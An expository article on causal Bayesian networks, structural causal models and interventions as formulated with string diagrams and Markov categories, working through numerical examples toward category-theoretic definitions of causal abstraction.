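# Causal models and interventions in string diagrams and Markov categories, and what they contribute to causal abstraction

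## Causal models, probability channels and string diagrams

A causal model describes mathematically how some variables affect others, in enough detail to predict what happens when someone intervenes to change one of them. In the standard framework, which Judea Pearl and his collaborators developed alongside Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines, a model consists of a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, together with associated probabilities. String diagrams can represent the graph and probabilities as one object, with wires for variables and boxes for processes. They come from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how processes compose. Markov categories supply the rules for these diagrams when the processes involve chance.

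A system often has several causal models. A physicist may model each of the roughly 10²² molecules in a litre of gas, or only the gas's temperature and pressure. One model of a trained neural network describes its individual units, and there may be a much shorter one in terms a person can follow. Causal abstraction studies when a coarse model is faithful to a fine one. When the mechanisms involve chance, there is more than one reasonable criterion for faithfulness, and string diagrams make the differences between these criteria easier to see.

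### Graphs, mechanisms and interventions

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) consists of vertices and arrows between them, with no path along the arrows that returns to its starting point. In causal work, the vertices are variables, and an arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y. The parents of a variable X, written Pa(X), are the variables with an arrow into X.

A causal Bayesian network adds numbers to a DAG. Each variable gets a finite set of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule giving a probability distribution over those values for every combination of values of the parents. A variable with no parents simply gets a distribution. Multiplying the mechanisms together yields the joint distribution of all the variables:

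P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | Pa(X₁)) × … × P(Xₙ | Pa(Xₙ))

A small example is the chain X → Y → Z, where X and Z take the values 0 and 1 and Y takes the values 0, 1 and 2. Its two interesting mechanisms are these:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Y = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of each Y, given X = 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Probability of each Y, given X = 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Probability that Z = 1, given each Y | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

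The values 1 and 2 of Y have the same effect on Z, which makes Y a natural candidate for coarse-graining.

*Causal models in string diagrams* (Lorenz and Tull, 2023) takes the mechanisms as given, whereas textbooks often start from the joint distribution and derive the mechanisms from it as conditional probabilities. The difference matters in the chain if X always equals 0. The joint distribution then contains no information about how Y behaves when X is 1, so any probabilities could fill the second row of the table. But predicting the result of forcing X to be 1 requires that row.

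A do-intervention, written do(X = x), forces X to take the value x by replacing its mechanism with that constant and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. This is different from observing that X = x. Suppose X is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Observing Y = 2 raises the probability of X = 1 from 0.5 to 0.25/0.30, or about 0.83, because Y = 2 is much more likely when X is 1. If Y is instead set to 2, its value gives no information about X, so the probability of X = 1 stays at 0.5. In both cases Z equals 1 with probability 0.7.

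A structural causal model describes the same situation in more detail. Each variable is a function of its parents and its own noise variable, and all the randomness comes from the noise. A do-intervention replaces one of these functions with a constant. Every causal Bayesian network comes from some structural model, and in cases of interest it comes from more than one. For example, two different structural versions of the mechanism for Z reproduce the last row of the table. In one, a noise variable U takes the values a, b and c with probabilities 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, and Z is 1 when U is a, or when U is b and Y is not 0. In the other, the noise is a pair of independent coin tosses, the first landing on 1 with probability 0.1 and the second with probability 0.7, and Z equals the first toss if Y is 0 and the second if it is not.

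But they differ on individual cases. Under the first version, changing Y from 0 to 1 never turns a Z of 1 into a 0. With the two coins, it does so 3 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.3). No experiment that sets Y and records Z can distinguish the versions; that requires a counterfactual question about what would have happened in the same case had Y been different. Lorenz and Tull attribute the gap between the second and third rungs of Pearl's causal hierarchy (association, intervention, counterfactual) to this non-uniqueness.

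### Channels and their composition

A category consists of objects and of morphisms between them. A morphism f from A to B can be followed by a morphism g from B to C, and the result, g ∘ f, is again a morphism. Composition is associative, and every object has an identity morphism that does nothing. In the category FStoch (some writers call it FinStoch) the objects are finite sets and a morphism from X to Y is a channel: a table with one row for each x in X, listing probabilities f(y | x) that add up to 1. The first two rows of the table above form a channel from X to Y. Sequential composition multiplies the two tables as matrices:

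(g ∘ f)(z | x) = Σ_y g(z | y) f(y | x)

Probability textbooks know this as the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation. It runs through every value that the middle variable could take, weights each by its probability, and forgets which one occurred. For the chain it gives

P(Z = 1 | X = 0) = 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34

P(Z = 1 | X = 1) = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.58

Because X has no causes within the model, these are also the probabilities of Z = 1 after do(X = 0) and do(X = 1). The calculation relies on the graph having no arrow from X to Z, which means that once Y has a value, the probability of Z doesn't depend on X.

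Channels also compose in parallel. Given f from X to W and g from Y to Z, the channel f ⊗ g runs both without any contact between them, and its probabilities multiply:

(f ⊗ g)(w, z | x, y) = f(w | x) g(z | y)

Its input is a pair of values, one from X and one from Y, so X ⊗ Y is the set of these pairs. The unit object I is a set with a single element. Pairing something with that element adds no information, and a channel out of I, called a state, has just one row, so it is a probability distribution. Distributions and conditional probabilities are therefore both channels in FStoch, and the same rule composes them. For example, composing a distribution over X with the chain gives the distribution of Z.

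A category with these two ways of composing, a unit, and the freedom to swap neighbouring wires is a symmetric monoidal category. A string diagram is a drawing of a morphism in such a category. Diagrams here are usually read up the page, with inputs at the bottom and outputs at the top. Sequential composition stacks one box on another and joins the wires, parallel composition sets boxes side by side, the identity is a bare wire, and the unit object is empty space. The chain becomes a column with, from bottom to top, a wire labelled X, a box, a wire labelled Y, a second box, and a wire labelled Z.

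*An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (Piedeleu and Zanasi, 2023) describes a string diagram as both a picture, which can be treated as a graph, and a piece of formal syntax built from elementary parts, like a program. André Joyal and Ross Street proved that an equation follows from the axioms of symmetric monoidal categories exactly when the diagrams on its two sides are the same up to deformation, which justifies reasoning with the picture. Sliding a box along its wire is therefore a valid step in a proof, and the diagrams don't need the brackets used in ordinary formulas.

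### Copying, discarding and determinism

Drawing causal graphs as string diagrams requires two operations besides plain wires and boxes, copying and discarding. The copy map on X takes a value x and returns the pair (x, x) with certainty, so that a variable can pass its value to several effects. The discard map takes any value and returns the single element of I, which removes variables that are not of interest. In probability, discarding an output means summing over it, which turns a joint distribution into a marginal one. To obtain the joint distribution of Y and Z given X in the chain, for instance, one copies Y, sends one copy to the box for Z and runs the other to the top of the page. The probability that Y = 1 and Z = 1, given X = 0, is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

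Copying a random value differs from drawing twice. Tossing a fair coin once and copying the result gives two heads or two tails, each with probability one half. Two separate tosses give four outcomes, each with probability one quarter. In both cases, each result on its own is heads with probability one half, so the marginals do not determine the joint distribution.

The same contrast yields a definition of determinism that never mentions functions. A morphism f from X to Y is deterministic if applying it and then copying the output has the same effect as copying the input and applying f to each copy separately:

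copy ∘ f = (f ⊗ f) ∘ copy

In FStoch, the probability that both outputs equal y is f(y | x) on the left and f(y | x)² on the right. These are equal only if f(y | x) is 0 or 1, so the deterministic channels of FStoch are the tables of zeros and ones, which are ordinary functions. In the chain, the two probabilities are 0.6 and 0.36 for X = 0 and Y = 0, so the mechanism for Y is not deterministic.

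By contrast, the matching equation for discarding, discard ∘ f = discard, always holds in FStoch. It means that running a channel f and discarding the whole output is the same as discarding the input, which is equivalent to every row of f adding up to 1.

These observations are nearly the definition of a Markov category, a symmetric monoidal category in which every object has a copy map and a discard map that satisfy a few laws. Copying and then discarding one of the copies does nothing. The two copies are interchangeable, and duplicating either one gives the same three copies. Copying or discarding a pair means copying or discarding each member. Every morphism also satisfies the discard equation. Dropping only this last law gives a copy-discard category, or cd-category.

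The category of tables with arbitrary non-negative entries is an example of the weaker structure, and it is useful for conditioning. Suppose that X = 0 and we keep only the cases in which Z = 1. The three values of Y then have weights 0.06, 0.21 and 0.07, which add up to 0.34. Dividing each weight by 0.34 turns them back into probabilities. The table of weights before this division is not a channel, because the weights don't add up to 1, but it is allowed in a cd-category.

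The definition developed over about a decade. Fong (2013), in his Oxford master's thesis *Causal Theories*, built a category from the DAG of a Bayesian network and interpreted it with stochastic maps. Cho and Jacobs (2017), in *Disintegration and Bayesian Inversion via String Diagrams* (journal version 2019), stated the axioms for copying and discarding explicitly and derived conditional probability from them. Fritz (2019) introduced the name "Markov category" in *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels* (final version 2020) and credits Peter Golubtsov with an earlier, slightly different version of the idea.

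Fritz compares working directly with measure theory to programming in machine code, and the axioms to a higher-level language. A proof from the axioms holds in every category that satisfies them. Besides FStoch, these include Stoch, whose objects are general measurable spaces and whose composition rule has an integral where FStoch has a sum. Other examples are a category of linear maps with Gaussian noise and a category of multivalued functions, which records what is possible but not how probable it is. In Stoch, Fritz gives examples of channels on certain badly behaved spaces that pass the test for determinism but do not come from any function. This cannot happen on standard Borel spaces, a class that covers the real line and most spaces of practical interest.

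### Functors and natural transformations

Comparing two models requires maps between categories and maps between those maps. A functor F from a category C to a category D assigns an object of D to each object of C and a morphism of D to each morphism of C, in such a way that identities go to identities and it makes no difference whether one composes before or after applying F:

F(g ∘ f) = F(g) ∘ F(f)

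Turning functions into tables is an example of a functor. It leaves each finite set unchanged and sends each function to a table of zeros and ones, and the table for "first f, then g" is the matrix product of the tables for f and g. A functor between Markov categories is also required to preserve parallel composition, copying and discarding, so that it maps each string diagram to another of the same shape. A causal model is a functor of this kind, from a category generated by its graph to a category of channels.

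Now take two functors F and G from C to D. A natural transformation α from F to G is a family of morphisms in D, one for each object of C, where α_A leads from F(A) to G(A). For every morphism f from A to B in C the family must satisfy

α_B ∘ F(f) = G(f) ∘ α_A

Carrying out the process in its F version and then translating the result gives the same outcome as translating the input first and then carrying out the process in its G version.

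The discard equation states that the discard maps form a natural transformation on FStoch, with F leaving everything as it is and G sending every object to I. The copy maps, with G sending A to A ⊗ A, would be natural only if every channel satisfied the determinism equation, and the mechanism for Y does not, since the two sides of the equation give 0.6 and 0.36. Naturality is a demanding condition because it must hold for every morphism of C. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) also require that every α_A in a Markov category be deterministic, so that the translation itself adds no randomness.

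### When one causal model abstracts another

Ordinary causal abstraction has the same outline. A function, usually written τ, converts the values of a low-level model into those of a high-level model. One can intervene on the low-level model and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and carry it out in the high-level model. The high-level model is an abstraction if both routes always lead to the same distribution. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) expresses this condition as the requirement "that interventions and transformations commute".

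Total cholesterol is the standard example of a failed causal abstraction. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease, but raising it did harm in some trials and helped in others. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) attributes the conflict to a bad translation between the fine and coarse models. Total cholesterol is the sum of low-density cholesterol, which promotes heart disease, and high-density cholesterol, which protects against it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount, one through each component, with opposite results. "Raise total cholesterol" is therefore one intervention in the coarse model but at least two in the fine one, and no single prediction fits both.

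Rubenstein and colleagues propose a general condition called an exact transformation. Each model comes with a list of permitted interventions, and a second map, alongside τ, sends the low-level list to the high-level one. For every intervention on the low-level list, intervening on the low-level model and then applying τ must give the same distribution as performing the corresponding intervention on the high-level model. Every high-level intervention must also come from some low-level one, so if people can physically carry out the low-level interventions, they can carry out the high-level ones too. Composing two exact transformations gives another exact transformation.

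Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, illustrate the definition with an election. Ninety-nine people vote on a proposition after a campaign has run neither, one or both of its advertisements. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and everyone in a group responds to the advertisements with the same probabilities. A coarse model that keeps only the group totals and the winner is an exact transformation of the fine-grained model if interventions are permitted only on the advertisements. If one may also set voter 3's vote, it becomes unclear how the group totals should change to match.

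That dependence on the list of interventions is also the definition's weakness. Beckers and Halpern construct two unrelated models, each starting from a single fixed situation, and the only intervention they permit is to change nothing. Because the definition tests only what happens under permitted interventions, a translation that sends everything in one model to the one outcome that occurs in the other satisfies it, in both directions. They therefore propose a series of stricter definitions. The strictest, which they expect to be most useful in practice, is constructive abstraction. Each high-level variable has its own cluster of low-level variables, the clusters don't overlap, and τ computes each high-level value from its cluster alone. Some low-level variables may belong to no cluster, and these are left out of the high-level model. The three groups of voters are clusters in this sense.

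The two routes of causal abstraction match the two sides of the naturality equation, with τ in place of α. Two recent proposals use this match to define an abstraction as a natural transformation between functors, but they differ on what f should range over. In *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025), the functors are the causal models themselves, so the equation must hold for each high-level mechanism separately. Lorenz and Tull apply the equation first to queries, the causal questions asked of a model, and treat agreement between mechanisms as an additional, stronger requirement.

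## A causal model as a functor from its graph

Both proposals treat a causal model as a functor from a category built from the model's graph. This category contains the string diagram that represents the graph, along with every other diagram that the same boxes can form. The functor assigns a set of values to each wire and a table of probabilities to each box.

### From graph to diagram

Lorenz and Tull illustrate the translation with a model of smoking and lung cancer. Its variables are a person's age (A), background conditions such as education and socio-economic status (B), whether the person smokes (S), and whether they develop lung cancer (L). Age affects background and cancer, background affects smoking and cancer, and smoking affects cancer. If a study records A, S and L but not B, then A, S and L are the outputs of the diagram and B is a latent variable.

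The recipe, which goes back to Fong, has three steps.

1. Draw one box for each variable, with the variable's parents as input wires and the variable itself as the only output wire. The box for A has no inputs, the box for B takes in A, the box for S takes in B, and the box for L takes in S, B and A.
2. Use copy maps to split each output wire into one end per child, plus one more if the variable is an output of the whole diagram. A needs three ends, B and S need two each, and L needs only one, so its wire stays whole.
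3. Run one end of each wire to the box of each child, and take any remaining end to the top of the page.

If a variable has no children and isn't an output, a discard map closes its wire. Because the graph has no cycles, each box can sit above the boxes of its parents, with every wire running up the page.

With a table of probabilities in each box, the diagram amounts to the formula

P(S, L, A) = Σ_B P(L | S, B, A) P(S | B) P(B | A) P(A)

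The four factors are the four boxes. The sum runs over B because the wire for B doesn't reach the top.

One can also recover the graph from the diagram. Lorenz and Tull define a network diagram as one made of single-output boxes, copy maps and discard maps, with a label on every wire, where a wire includes all its branches. Different wires have different labels, and each label reaches the top at most once and enters any given box at most once. The corresponding graph has a vertex for each box and an arrow from X to Y whenever the wire X enters the box for Y. Lorenz and Tull show that the two procedures undo each other, so DAGs with a chosen set of outputs correspond one to one with network diagrams that have no inputs, up to renaming and the laws of a cd-category.

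### The syntax category and its functors

The objects of the syntax category of a graph G are lists of variables, in which a variable may appear more than once. Its morphisms are all the diagrams, including the network diagram, that one can build from the mechanism boxes by copying, discarding and crossing wires. The category is free, meaning that it has no other morphisms and that two diagrams are equal only when the laws imply that they are. Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Markov Categories, Causal Theories, and the Do-calculus*, describe this as "no junk no noise".

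For the chain X → Y → Z, three boxes generate infinitely many diagrams. One stacks the box for Z on the box for Y to give a diagram from X to Z. Another copies X and feeds the copies into two separate boxes for Y, which represents sampling Y twice for the same value of X. None of these diagrams contains probabilities yet.

Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi (2018), in *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery*, proved that the Bayesian networks based on G correspond one to one with the structure-preserving functors from the syntax category of G to FStoch, the category of stochastic matrices. Their version of the syntax category also has a uniform state for each variable, which is a box without inputs that makes all values equally likely. Their functors preserve these states.

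The proof starts with a Bayesian network, which assigns each variable a finite set of values and each variable's box a table of conditional probabilities. These choices determine the functor on every other diagram, because a functor must preserve stacking, placing side by side, copying and discarding. For the chain, three sets and three tables determine the functor, which must send the diagram from X to Z to the matrix product calculated earlier. Any such choice defines a functor, because the free category has no equations between mechanism boxes that a table could violate. Conversely, a functor determines a Bayesian network through the sets and tables it assigns to the variables and their boxes.

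The theorem relies on defining a Bayesian network by its tables, because the joint distribution does not always determine every row, as in the chain with X always equal to 0. Fong had already distinguished a causal model, which chooses a factorisation of the joint distribution, from a Bayesian network, which only requires that a suitable one exist.

Fong called his syntax category a causal theory and allowed models of it in any symmetric monoidal category. A model in the category of sets and functions describes deterministic causes, and one in the category of relations describes which outcomes are possible. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* has a similar definition, but the target can be any Markov category. Fong did not include the law that applying a box and then discarding its output is the same as discarding its input. Yin and Zhang point out that one of his main results needs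 this law, and they rebuild the causal theory as a free Markov category.

Separating syntax from numbers shows which calculations the graph alone supports. Fong proved that a diagram can connect an input v to an output v′ only if v is an ancestor of v′ or the same variable. The syntax category of the chain therefore has no diagram for inferring X from Y. The earlier inference from Y = 2 to a probability of 0.83 for X = 1 used Bayes' rule, which depends on the numbers in the tables.

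Fong applies this to Simpson's paradox. In his invented trial, a treatment raises the recovery rate among patients with healthy blood pressure and also among the rest, yet overall 39 per cent recover with treatment and 42 per cent without. If the treatment affects blood pressure, the treatment wire enters the boxes for both blood pressure and recovery, and the resulting channel gives recovery probabilities of 0.39 with treatment and 0.42 without. If blood pressure instead influences who receives treatment, its box does not take treatment as an input. The only diagram that connects treatment to recovery then samples blood pressure independently of treatment. From the same data, it gives probabilities of 0.51 with treatment and 0.34 without, which favours treatment, whereas the first graph favours withholding it.

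### A causal structure as a morphism

Fritz and Klingler (2022), in *The d-separation criterion in Categorical Probability*, use the same ingredients differently. They start with a stock of wire types and box types and form the free Markov category on them, using a construction from Fritz and Liang (2022), in *Free gs-monoidal categories and free Markov categories* ("gs-monoidal category" is another name for a cd-category). A causal structure is then a single morphism φ in this category, in which each wire reaches an output at most once. They call it a generalised causal model. A distribution p is compatible with φ if there is some functor F with

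p = F(φ)

In the earlier example, the result of a coin toss is copied, so the two outcomes always match. This distribution isn't compatible with a φ made of two unconnected boxes, because every functor sends that diagram to a product of two distributions, as for two separate coin tosses. The distribution is compatible with a φ in which the first coin's wire also feeds the box for the second.

Jacobs and colleagues take the functor F as the model and compute the distribution F(φ) from it, whereas Fritz and Klingler take φ and p as given and ask whether any suitable F exists. Their formulation is convenient for testing a causal hypothesis against data, and they show that in many cases one can determine whether F exists using d-separation, a criterion based on whether parts of the diagram are connected. It is less convenient for predicting the result of an intervention, because several functors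 can yield the same p but give different predictions for what happens when someone forces a variable to take a new value.

Generalised causal models include more than DAGs. A diagram comes from a DAG exactly when it has no inputs, every wire is an output and every box has a single output wire. Fritz and Klingler also allow the same box to occur several times. In a Markov decision process, the box that turns the current state and action into the next state occurs once for each time step. Repeating a box constrains the data. Two independent coins, one fair and one that lands heads with probability 0.7, are compatible with two boxes of different types but not with two boxes of the same type. In the syntax category of a DAG, each variable has its own box, so one has to impose the equality of two mechanisms separately.

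Boxes with several outputs are more contentious. Fritz and Klingler let a single box produce two correlated variables. Lorenz and Tull argue that a mechanism should have one output if causal relations ultimately rest on functions. A function with two outputs always splits into two functions, each receiving a copy of the input, so any correlation between the outputs must come from that input. A stochastic box doesn't always split this way, as the copied coin shows.

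Over finite sets, the two positions allow the same distributions. One can replace a box that produces a correlated pair with a latent variable whose value is the whole pair and two boxes that each output one member. Fritz and Klingler accept that such workarounds exist. The disagreement is about whether the graph should have to contain the extra variable.

### Latent variables and inputs

A latent variable is a wire that does not reach the top of the diagram. Hiding a variable is easy when the functor is already given: discarding B at the top of the smoking diagram cancels one of its copies and leaves the functor unchanged, including the full table for B. The compatibility question becomes harder, because the search for F now includes every possible set of values for the latent variable. Some structures then exclude no distribution of the observed variables. For example, if B is a latent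 common cause of X and Y and may take any finite number of values, every joint distribution of X and Y on finite sets is compatible with the structure, because the value of B can be the pair of values that X and Y take.

Lorenz and Tull define an open DAG as a DAG in which some vertices without parents are marked as inputs, and an open causal model as a model with mechanisms for every variable except the inputs. In a network diagram, an input is a wire that starts at the bottom of the page with no box beneath it. The correspondence between graphs and network diagrams extends to this case. The syntax category has no boxes for the inputs, so the functor assigns each input a set of values but no mechanism.

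An open model yields a channel from its inputs to its outputs, rather than the distribution an ordinary model yields. If we remove the box for X from the chain, we get the channel from X to Z with the probabilities 0.34 and 0.58, and the model no longer specifies how common X = 1 is. A variable can also be both an input and an output. If we remove the box for age from the smoking model, the age wire enters at the bottom, and one of its copies runs straight to the top.

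Open models can be joined when the outputs of one match the inputs of another. The combined model merges the matching variables and keeps the mechanisms of both. Lorenz and Tull show that open models form a symmetric monoidal category under this operation. Any part of a larger network diagram can thus itself serve as a causal model. Deleting a box to create an input is also one of the steps in representing an intervention.

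Fritz and Klingler don't need to define inputs separately, because a morphism in a free Markov category may already have them. When it does, compatibility applies to a channel instead of a distribution.

### Three choices of syntax

The laws of the syntax category determine which diagrams count as the same morphism. One of the three common choices is a Cartesian category, in which every morphism satisfies the discard and determinism equations from the previous section.

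| Syntax | Does a box vanish when its output is discarded? | Is copying a box's output the same as duplicating the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Free cd-category | No | No |
| Free Markov category | Yes | No |
| Free Cartesian category | Yes | Yes |

For the chain with X as its only output, the recipe gives three boxes, with a discard map on top of the box for Z. In the free cd-category, the diagram stays in this form. In the free Markov category, the box for Z vanishes and leaves a discard on Y. The box for Y then vanishes too, leaving only the box for X. Fritz and Klingler call this process normalisation and note that the result doesn't depend on the order in which the boxes are removed.

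Normalisation simplifies calculations by removing mechanisms that cannot affect the answer, but it also removes information about the graph. The normalised diagram of the chain with only X observed is the same as that of a graph whose single vertex is X. The one-to-one correspondence with DAGs therefore needs the weaker laws of a cd-category.

The first two rows of the table give the same models in FStoch. Every channel satisfies the discard equation, so a functor from the free cd-category sends any two diagrams that the Markov laws identify to the same channel.

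The Cartesian law excludes some models. It makes the diagram that draws Y twice from the same X equal to the diagram that draws Y once and copies the result. A functor must send equal diagrams to equal channels, but the chain's table for Y fails the earlier test for determinism, so it gives different channels for these two diagrams. No functor from the free Cartesian category can therefore assign that table to the box for Y. Only functions satisfy the law, so this syntax suits models without chance. The choice of syntax matters again for abstraction, where Lorenz and Tull consider maps between syntax categories.

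### Opening a box into a function and a noise source

A structural causal model puts the functions and the randomness in separate boxes. To turn a Bayesian network into one, replace each stochastic box c, which leads from the parents of X to X, by two boxes. The first is a function f that takes the same parents and one additional input U. The second is a box λ with no inputs, which supplies U with a probability distribution. The replacement must leave the overall channel unchanged:

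c = f ∘ (id ⊗ λ)

Here id stands for the parents' wires, which pass straight into f. The noise variable U feeds only f and is never an output.

One construction always works for finite sets. The noise is a list with one independently drawn value of the variable for each combination of its parents' values, and f picks the entry for the combination that occurs. In the chain, the noise for Y is a pair with nine possible values. Its first entry has the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 from the row for X = 0, and its second has the probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 from the row for X = 1. The pair (0, 2) therefore has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and when it occurs, Y is 0 if X is 0 and 2 if X is 1. Summing over the pairs gives back the original table.

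Opening the box also shows why duplicating a stochastic mechanism differs from copying its result. One can duplicate the function freely if both copies receive the same noise, because the two values of Y then always agree. Duplicating the whole box also duplicates λ, so the two functions receive independent noise and the values of Y can differ.

The replacement is a functor π from the syntax category of the original graph to that of a larger graph with a noise vertex for every variable. It sends each stochastic box to the diagram made of f and λ. If a functor M on the larger category is the structural model, then M ∘ π is the Bayesian network. The two versions of the mechanism for Z in the previous section are different choices of M with the same M ∘ π, so they agree on every experiment that sets Y and records Z.

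Lorenz and Tull treat this refinement as the simplest kind of abstraction between the components of two models. The original variables have the same values at both levels, so the translation τ is the identity, and each high-level box equals a diagram of low-level boxes. Another of their examples has the same form, but a neural network implements each mechanism instead of f and λ.

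## Interventions as changes to the diagram

Let X and Y each take the values 0 and 1. Suppose X is a fair coin toss, and Y equals 1 with probability 0.2 when X is 0 and 0.8 when X is 1. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) then have probability 0.4 each, and the other two pairs have probability 0.1 each. Swapping X and Y leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a second model gives the same joint distribution. In that model, Y is a fair coin toss, and X equals 1 with probability 0.2 when Y is 0 and 0.8 when Y is 1.

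The first model has the graph X → Y and the second has Y → X. The intervention do(X = 1) replaces the box for X with the constant 1. In the first model the box for Y receives that constant, so Y equals 1 with probability 0.8. In the second model the box for Y has no inputs, so Y still equals 1 with probability 0.5.

A rule that takes only the joint distribution as input can't be right for both models, because it would have to return two different answers from the same four probabilities. Composing the boxes into a single channel loses the information about which boxes went into it. An intervention therefore has to change the diagram before the functor maps it to probabilities. If X and Y may also have a hidden common cause, the same data allow any answer from 0.4 to 0.9. The cases in which X was already 1 contribute 0.4, and the other half can contribute anything from 0 to 0.5, because the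 data don't show what Y would have been in those cases had X been 1.

### Cutting a box

Jacobs and colleagues define, for each variable A, a functor cut_A from the syntax category to itself, known as an endofunctor. It leaves every wire unchanged, along with every box except the one for A. It sends the box for A to a diagram that discards A's parents and outputs A's uniform state. These choices determine the whole functor, which replaces the box for A wherever it occurs. If F is the original model, the model after the intervention is

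F ∘ cut_A

In the graph X → Y, cutting X changes nothing, because X is already a fair coin without parents. In Y → X, cutting X removes the wire from Y and leaves two independent fair coins, so each pair of values has probability 0.25. Cutting X corresponds to a randomised trial in which someone assigns X by tossing a coin and then records Y. Among the cases with X = 1, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.8 for the first graph and 0.5 for the second, as before. Lorenz and Tull show with diagrams that cutting a variable and then conditioning on one of its values gives the same result as a do-intervention that sets the value. Their derivation needs every value to have positive probability after the cut, which the uniform state guarantees.

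Defining the cut as a functor, rather than just erasing one box and drawing another, ensures that the result doesn't depend on how someone drew the model, because a functor sends equal diagrams to equal diagrams. A functor also preserves composition, so one can cut a model piece by piece and reassemble it. Pieces without the box for A stay unchanged. In the formalism, then, an intervention on one mechanism leaves the others alone by definition. That anyone can do this in practice is a separate assumption, which the causal literature calls the autonomy of mechanisms.

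F ∘ cut_A is also a structure-preserving functor on the same syntax category, so it is a Bayesian network on the same graph. The arrows into A remain in the graph but have no effect, because every row of A's new table is the same.

This approach is limited by its reliance on the uniform state, which exists for a finite set but not for the integers or the real line. It also always uses this state as the replacement, so setting a variable to a particular value takes the extra step of conditioning.

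### Replacing and opening mechanisms

Lorenz and Tull start from a much broader definition, in which an intervention is any change to a model's mechanisms that yields another causal model with the same variables and outputs, even if the arrows change. Taken literally, this allows an intervention to replace the model with any other on the same variables, but in practice an intervention changes one mechanism or a few.

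A breaking intervention replaces the mechanism for X with a distribution ρ that does not depend on X's former parents. If ρ is uniform, this is a cut, and if ρ puts all its probability on one value x, it is do(X = x). A copy map turns a constant into two separate constants, so do(X = x) splits the diagram into the value x and a remainder with x plugged in. A random value, like the copied coin toss, does not split this way, so after a cut X stays correlated with its effects.

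For do-interventions, the split yields a standard formula, the truncated factorisation. For a set T of variables and values t,

P(V | do(T = t)) = product of P(X | Pa(X)) over all X not in T

whenever the values of V, the full set of variables, agree with T = t, and the probability is 0 otherwise. In the diagram, the missing factors are the boxes that the intervention removed. Yin and Zhang note that one can take this formula as the defining axiom of a causal Bayesian network.

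Soft interventions alter a mechanism without overriding it. In the simplest kind, which Lorenz and Tull call local, the old mechanism runs first and a second channel then processes its output. For example, in the earlier chain X → Y → Z, a new channel might reset Y to 0 half of the time and otherwise leave it alone. The probability that Z = 1 would then fall from 0.34 to 0.22 when X is 0, and from 0.58 to 0.34 when X is 1. X would still affect Z, but the difference it makes to this probability would halve from 0.24 to 0.12, whereas do(Y = 0) would reduce it to zero.

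The second channel may also take in variables that were not parents before. Lorenz and Tull give the example of a public health policy that gives people aged 21 or younger a 90 per cent probability of not smoking and leaves older people unaffected. The new mechanism depends on age, so the intervention adds an arrow from age to smoking. Another kind of intervention swaps the mechanisms of two variables that have the same set of values. Each variable's new mechanism then depends on the other's old one, so the swap can't be described as two unrelated changes.

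Some changes affect only the graph. Trimming deletes an arrow from a parent that makes no difference to the mechanism's table, and padding adds such an arrow. A breaking intervention in this framework includes trimming, which is why it removes the arrows that cut_A keeps. But an arrow that trimming would delete can still represent a causal dependence. Suppose Y is 1 exactly when X differs from a hidden fair coin U. Then Y is a fair coin whatever X is, so trimming would delete the arrow from X to Y, even though X determines Y once U is fixed. Lorenz and Tull therefore treat trimming as a convenience for calculation and do not require every causal arrow to affect the probabilities.

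A breaking intervention can be divided into two steps. Opening X removes its mechanism, which leaves an open model with X as an input. Feeding a state into that input completes the intervention. A constant x gives do(X = x), and the uniform state gives a cut. The state can also be a value from a run of the same model on another input, as in an interchange intervention.

In the two-variable example, opening X in the graph X → Y gives the channel from X to Y with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. Opening X in Y → X gives a channel that discards its input and tosses a fair coin. Each channel contains the distributions of Y under both do(X = 0) and do(X = 1). Causal texts write this channel as P(Y | do(X)), with no value specified for X.

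As a functor, the opened model is F restricted to the diagrams that do not use the box for X. The deleted box needs no replacement, so opening works equally well for variables with infinitely many values.

### Cycles and successive interventions

An intervention that adds parents to a variable can create a cycle. For example, if an intervention on the chain X → Y → Z gives X a new mechanism that depends on Z, each variable becomes a cause of itself, and the diagram's wires can no longer all run up the page. Lorenz and Tull's definition rules this out by requiring the result to be another acyclic model. In their 2026 paper, they apply the same test to sets of interventions, so a set defines queries for a model only if none of its interventions creates a cycle. Breaking and opening never create cycles, since they add no arrows.

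Interventions that each pass the test alone can fail it when combined. Suppose there is no arrow between two variables X and Y. One soft intervention makes X depend on Y, and another makes Y depend on X. Either is acceptable by itself, but together they form a cycle. So whether a soft intervention is allowed can depend on which ones came before it.

The order of interventions can matter even without cycles. Setting X to 1 and then applying a local intervention that flips its value leaves X at 0, while the reverse order leaves it at 1. Do-interventions on different variables give the same result in either order, and when two act on the same variable, the later one determines its value.

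Cuts are simpler. A and B can be cut in either order with the same result, because each functor changes a different box and neither replacement contains a mechanism. Cutting A twice is the same as cutting it once, because no box for A remains after the first cut. Openings behave the same way, and opening several variables gives a channel that takes a value for each variable.

### Effects as diagrams that already exist

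Opening a variable leaves a diagram made of the original model's other boxes. The free category already contains every diagram one can build from those boxes, so Yin and Zhang pick out the right diagram without altering the original. For lists of variables t and v, they define a morphism [v‖t] from t to v, the causal effect of t on v, which Fong had earlier called a causal conditional.

The diagram includes the variables in t and v, and every variable on a directed path that ends in v and does not pass through or end in t. Each variable in t contributes an input wire and no box, while every other included variable contributes its mechanism box exactly once. Copy maps then split each variable's wire so that it reaches all of that variable's included children, with one extra copy if the variable is in v.

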